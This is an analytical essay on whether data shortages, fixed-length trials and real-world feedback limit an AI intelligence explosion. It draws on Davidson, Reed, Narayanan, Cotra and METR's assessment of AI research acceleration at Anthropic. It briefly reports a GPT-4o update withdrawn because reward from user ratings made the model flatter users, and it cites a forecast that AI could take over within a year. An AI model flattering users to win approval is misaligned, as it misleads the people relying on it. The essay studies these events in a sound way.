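Davidson's September essay for Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company lacks quantity if it needs more of what it already has, such as extra coding exercises of the same difficulty. It lacks quality if its data teach the right skill to too low a standard. It lacks coverage if the data leave out a skill entirely. For example, it might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

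Davidson also divides future progress into three phases. In the first, companies scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy. The table shows where Davidson expects shortages.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
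| Automating AI research | Already limits the gains from larger training runs | Already limits the gains from larger training runs | Could cause a long delay if training on one research task helps little with others |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve once it passes the best human work | Human writing about old methods becomes less useful as AI invents new ones |
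| Broad deployment | Small problem if AI learns as efficiently as people | Small problem, because people also learn from messy data | Main shortage, since AI will not have practised most jobs |

Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the first phase, which ends when a company would make as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. People and AIs have different strengths, so Davidson guesses that together they might then contribute ten times as much as the people alone.

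During the explosion, researchers could reuse the same data in every experiment, so they would not need a growing supply. Data quality is a bigger problem than quantity. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill, such as by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than these experts, it will have to use scarce computing power to create better examples than any it has seen. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

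Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it leaves out computing power. Some new methods work well only in larger models, and Davidson says a lack of extra computing power could very plausibly prevent an explosion even if a data shortage did not.

### Handicaps that stay constant and handicaps that grow

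Davidson argues that a data shortage can slow every step of the explosion without stopping the acceleration. Without human examples to copy, each new generation of AI is harder to build, but by about the same amount each time. If each step would otherwise be shorter than the last, it still will be when every step takes 50% longer.

To test this argument, suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 80% as long as the one before. Step n then takes

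12 × 0.8^(n − 1) months.

The table compares this with three kinds of delay. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Delay | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 54 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18.0 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 80 |
| The handicap starts at 50% longer and multiplies by 1.3 each step | 18.0 | 18.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 216 |
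| Every step includes a four-month trial | 16.0 | 13.6 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 94 |

Davidson is right about a constant handicap, but if the handicap grows by a factor of more than 1.25 at each step, the steps get longer and the acceleration stops. This could happen if AI depends on human data more than Davidson expects. The Forethought essay notes that purely synthetic training data often works less well than a mixture that includes human data. If the share of useful human data shrinks with each generation, the handicap will grow.

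Davidson expects the cost of learning newly invented methods to disappear once AI can master an idea from a few papers, as people do. Data in many fields are already close to the best human standard, so the handicap from data quality may be small if progress in those fields has not slowed.

The four-month trial does not get shorter as the rest of the work speeds up, so the steps in that row keep getting shorter but can never take less than four months. Without the trial, even an endless series of steps would take no more than 60 months, but with it, progress would settle at about three steps a year. Davidson's argument therefore covers handicaps proportional to the work but not trials of fixed length. Fixed trials would matter less if only a few steps needed them, and most AI research is done on computers.

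### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson's figure of 300 years of experience from 1,000 people recording their work for four months is correct, since 4,000 months is about 333 years. The recordings would cover roughly 690,000 working hours. Someone who trains for two years gets about 4,000 hours, so the recordings would contain around 170 times as much experience.

That would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but not for today's methods. If AI needed 100,000 to a million times as much job experience as a person does, which is Forethought's ratio for text, it would have to become about 600 to 6,000 times as efficient at learning before the recordings were enough. Davidson's estimate therefore depends on the explosion first producing a much better learning algorithm.

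Short recordings, however many, would also miss what happens over months or years. None would follow a teacher through a full school year or show a builder discovering that last year's foundations had cracked. Old records could fill some of these gaps.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to recording people at work in every occupation. The US government's O*NET database lists about 1,000 occupations, so recording 1,000 people in each would take about a million people. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing power. Recruiting and equipping a million people within a few months might be harder than paying them.

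Reed's doubts about recording chipmakers at work apply to other jobs too, though Transformer reported them before Davidson published the estimate. If the first recordings did not suit the training method, researchers would need time to learn how to use them before trying again. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years. If each round took four months of recording and two of analysis, three rounds would take 18 months. Companies could work on many jobs at once, so the total time depends on how much the lessons from one job help with the others.

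The recordings would also leave out some knowledge. A camera can show an engineer adjusting a machine, but not the faint change in sound that prompted the adjustment. Asking engineers to narrate their work helps only when they can explain what they noticed.

Davidson is less sure that companies would share their data. A firm's records may give it an advantage, and a developer that trained on them could sell the resulting skill to the firm's rivals. Davidson suggests developers could pay more than a firm's expected future profits, perhaps in their own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to one firm. Alternatively, a developer could train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it.

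Exclusive deals would protect the firm but leave each model with less training data. If the 1,000 recorded accountants worked for 50 firms, each firm's model would learn from about seven years of experience instead of 333. Employees might also refuse to help train their replacements. Davidson still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because a firm that held out would struggle against rivals that had automated. Public hospitals and schools face much less competitive pressure.

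### How a small unavoidable delay limits the total speed

A simple model shows why a small amount of real-world testing could matter so much. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let f be the fraction of development time that goes on trials nobody can hurry, and suppose AI makes everything else s times as fast. The total speed-up is then

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If s is 100, the total speed-up is about 2 when f is 0.5, 9 when f is 0.1, and 50 when f is 0.01. Ten years of work would then take about five years, 13 months or ten weeks.

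When f is 0.1, doubling s from 100 to 200 raises the total speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6, but halving f while keeping s at 100 raises it to 16.8. A developer in that position would gain far more from eliminating trials than from making its AI researchers think faster.

Neither side states its view in terms of f, but their arguments suggest what they would choose. Davidson would set f close to zero during the explosion and treat data collection for ordinary jobs as a later stage lasting months. Reed would set it much higher because he doubts that researchers can recognise a better learning algorithm without varied real problems. Arvind Narayanan would probably include the time customers take to trust a system whose mistakes are expensive.

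The value of f can also change as methods improve. AlphaFold removed the need for many laboratory measurements, and a learner that needs less experience would need fewer trials. But f could rise if developers ran out of improvements they could make on computers and turned to work that depends on factories or patients. The formula also assumes that trials and other work don't overlap, so a company that designs its next system while testing the current one will lose less time than the formula implies.

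A similar limit already applies to AI companies, although their bottleneck is more likely to be computing time and human decisions than physical trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If overall progress has only doubled, as METR estimates, then setting s to 8 and the total to 2 gives an f of about 0.43. This figure is very rough because the two measurements cover different periods and writing more code is not the same as working faster.

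Readers of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa applied similar reasoning to the code itself. If coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can substitute for the other half, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in the amount of code would then mean that much of the extra code is less valuable, or that AI has sped up the other work too.

### Developers already learn from their users

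Leading developers are less isolated than the data centre in Reed's argument. More than a billion people use AI, and developers can learn from them while continuing their own research. How much developers learn depends on what data they are allowed to use and what a conversation reveals.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations unless users opted out, but their standard terms for business customers excluded training by default. Davidson notes that promising never to train on a client's data now helps win business. Developers can therefore get a student's essay questions more easily than an insurer's claims records, even though the claims records would teach them more about work.

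Companies can also study how people use a product without training on users' conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, uses AI to group conversations by topic, so that staff can see broad patterns without reading individual chats. A company can use these patterns to decide what its next training environments should cover.

Feedback from real people can be gathered very quickly. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described training a model that suggests the next piece of code. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough responses for the next round of training took two hours or less. The improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

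But a user's reaction is not always a good measure of success. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check. This is another example of Goodhart's law, this time with scores from real people. Many conversations also end before anyone knows the outcome, such as whether advice about a lease was correct.

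Developers may not gather as much real-world feedback as they could. In her 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra worried that companies would do just enough product work to keep investors interested and use their AI mainly for AI research. Narayanan thought this was unlikely because he expects much of the learning to require deployment.

### The pace inside AI companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before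 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

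Outsiders cannot check much of the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped show how large f is in AI research.

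Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

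The two statements may be compatible. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important to a new model without speeding up overall progress if other steps were still slow. The pace may also have changed since the October report. Google DeepMind has released several models in quick succession, but the frequency of releases doesn't measure progress.

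Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from the recent evidence. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

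Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects full automation later. He gave a median estimate of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These estimates conflict less with METR's findings than they appear to, because full automation includes every job and METR studied one company's research. Research could move twice as fast for years while construction or nursing changed slowly.

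Rapid progress in AI companies therefore does not show how much real-world feedback AI needs. METR's estimate mainly concerns well-specified tasks, for which feedback is easy to get, and in its November tests the models still did poorly on tasks that required judgement. The benchmark index also does not measure how much experience a model needs to learn a new job, which is what Davidson's deployment phase depends on.

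Forecasts about software have sometimes been too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best models would complete half of software tasks that take people 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked too conservative, because a new model had raised that length from about five hours to about 12. The interval around the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump was unclear. The underestimate was also in a field where developers can test almost everything on a computer.

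### Evidence that would count against a speed limit

In his 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan named signs that would count against the view that the outside world limits AI progress. The first two, strong transfer from games and convincing simulations, have partly appeared. GPT-6 Astra can master unfamiliar games and control robots, though robot data in its training may have helped. Some simulators rank robot policies well, but simulated customers are still noticeably easier to serve than real ones.

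Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. The humanoid robot that learned in simulation to carry objects between tables partly meets this test, but its task was narrow and involved no people. Self-driving cars still needed many millions of miles on real roads.

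He also said that a reliable agent for shopping or wedding planning would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. The losses in Andon Labs' trial of AI-run online businesses do not rule out such an agent, because starting a profitable business in 77 hours is much harder than buying the right shoes.

As a simpler sign, Cotra proposed a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights without special setup, and that worked well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He agreed that this would be a big shift if it came in 2025 or 2026. Products that attempt these tasks have existed since 2025. To tell whether they pass this test, researchers would need to know how often users let them act unchecked and how often they make expensive mistakes.

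Heavy use of AI inside the companies that build it is the sign that has come closest to appearing. Cotra imagined finding AI systems at these companies that worked at the level of a team leader, handled procurement and moved significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on how much research their AIs lead or complete are a step in that direction, but they do not show that AI controls budgets or purchasing.
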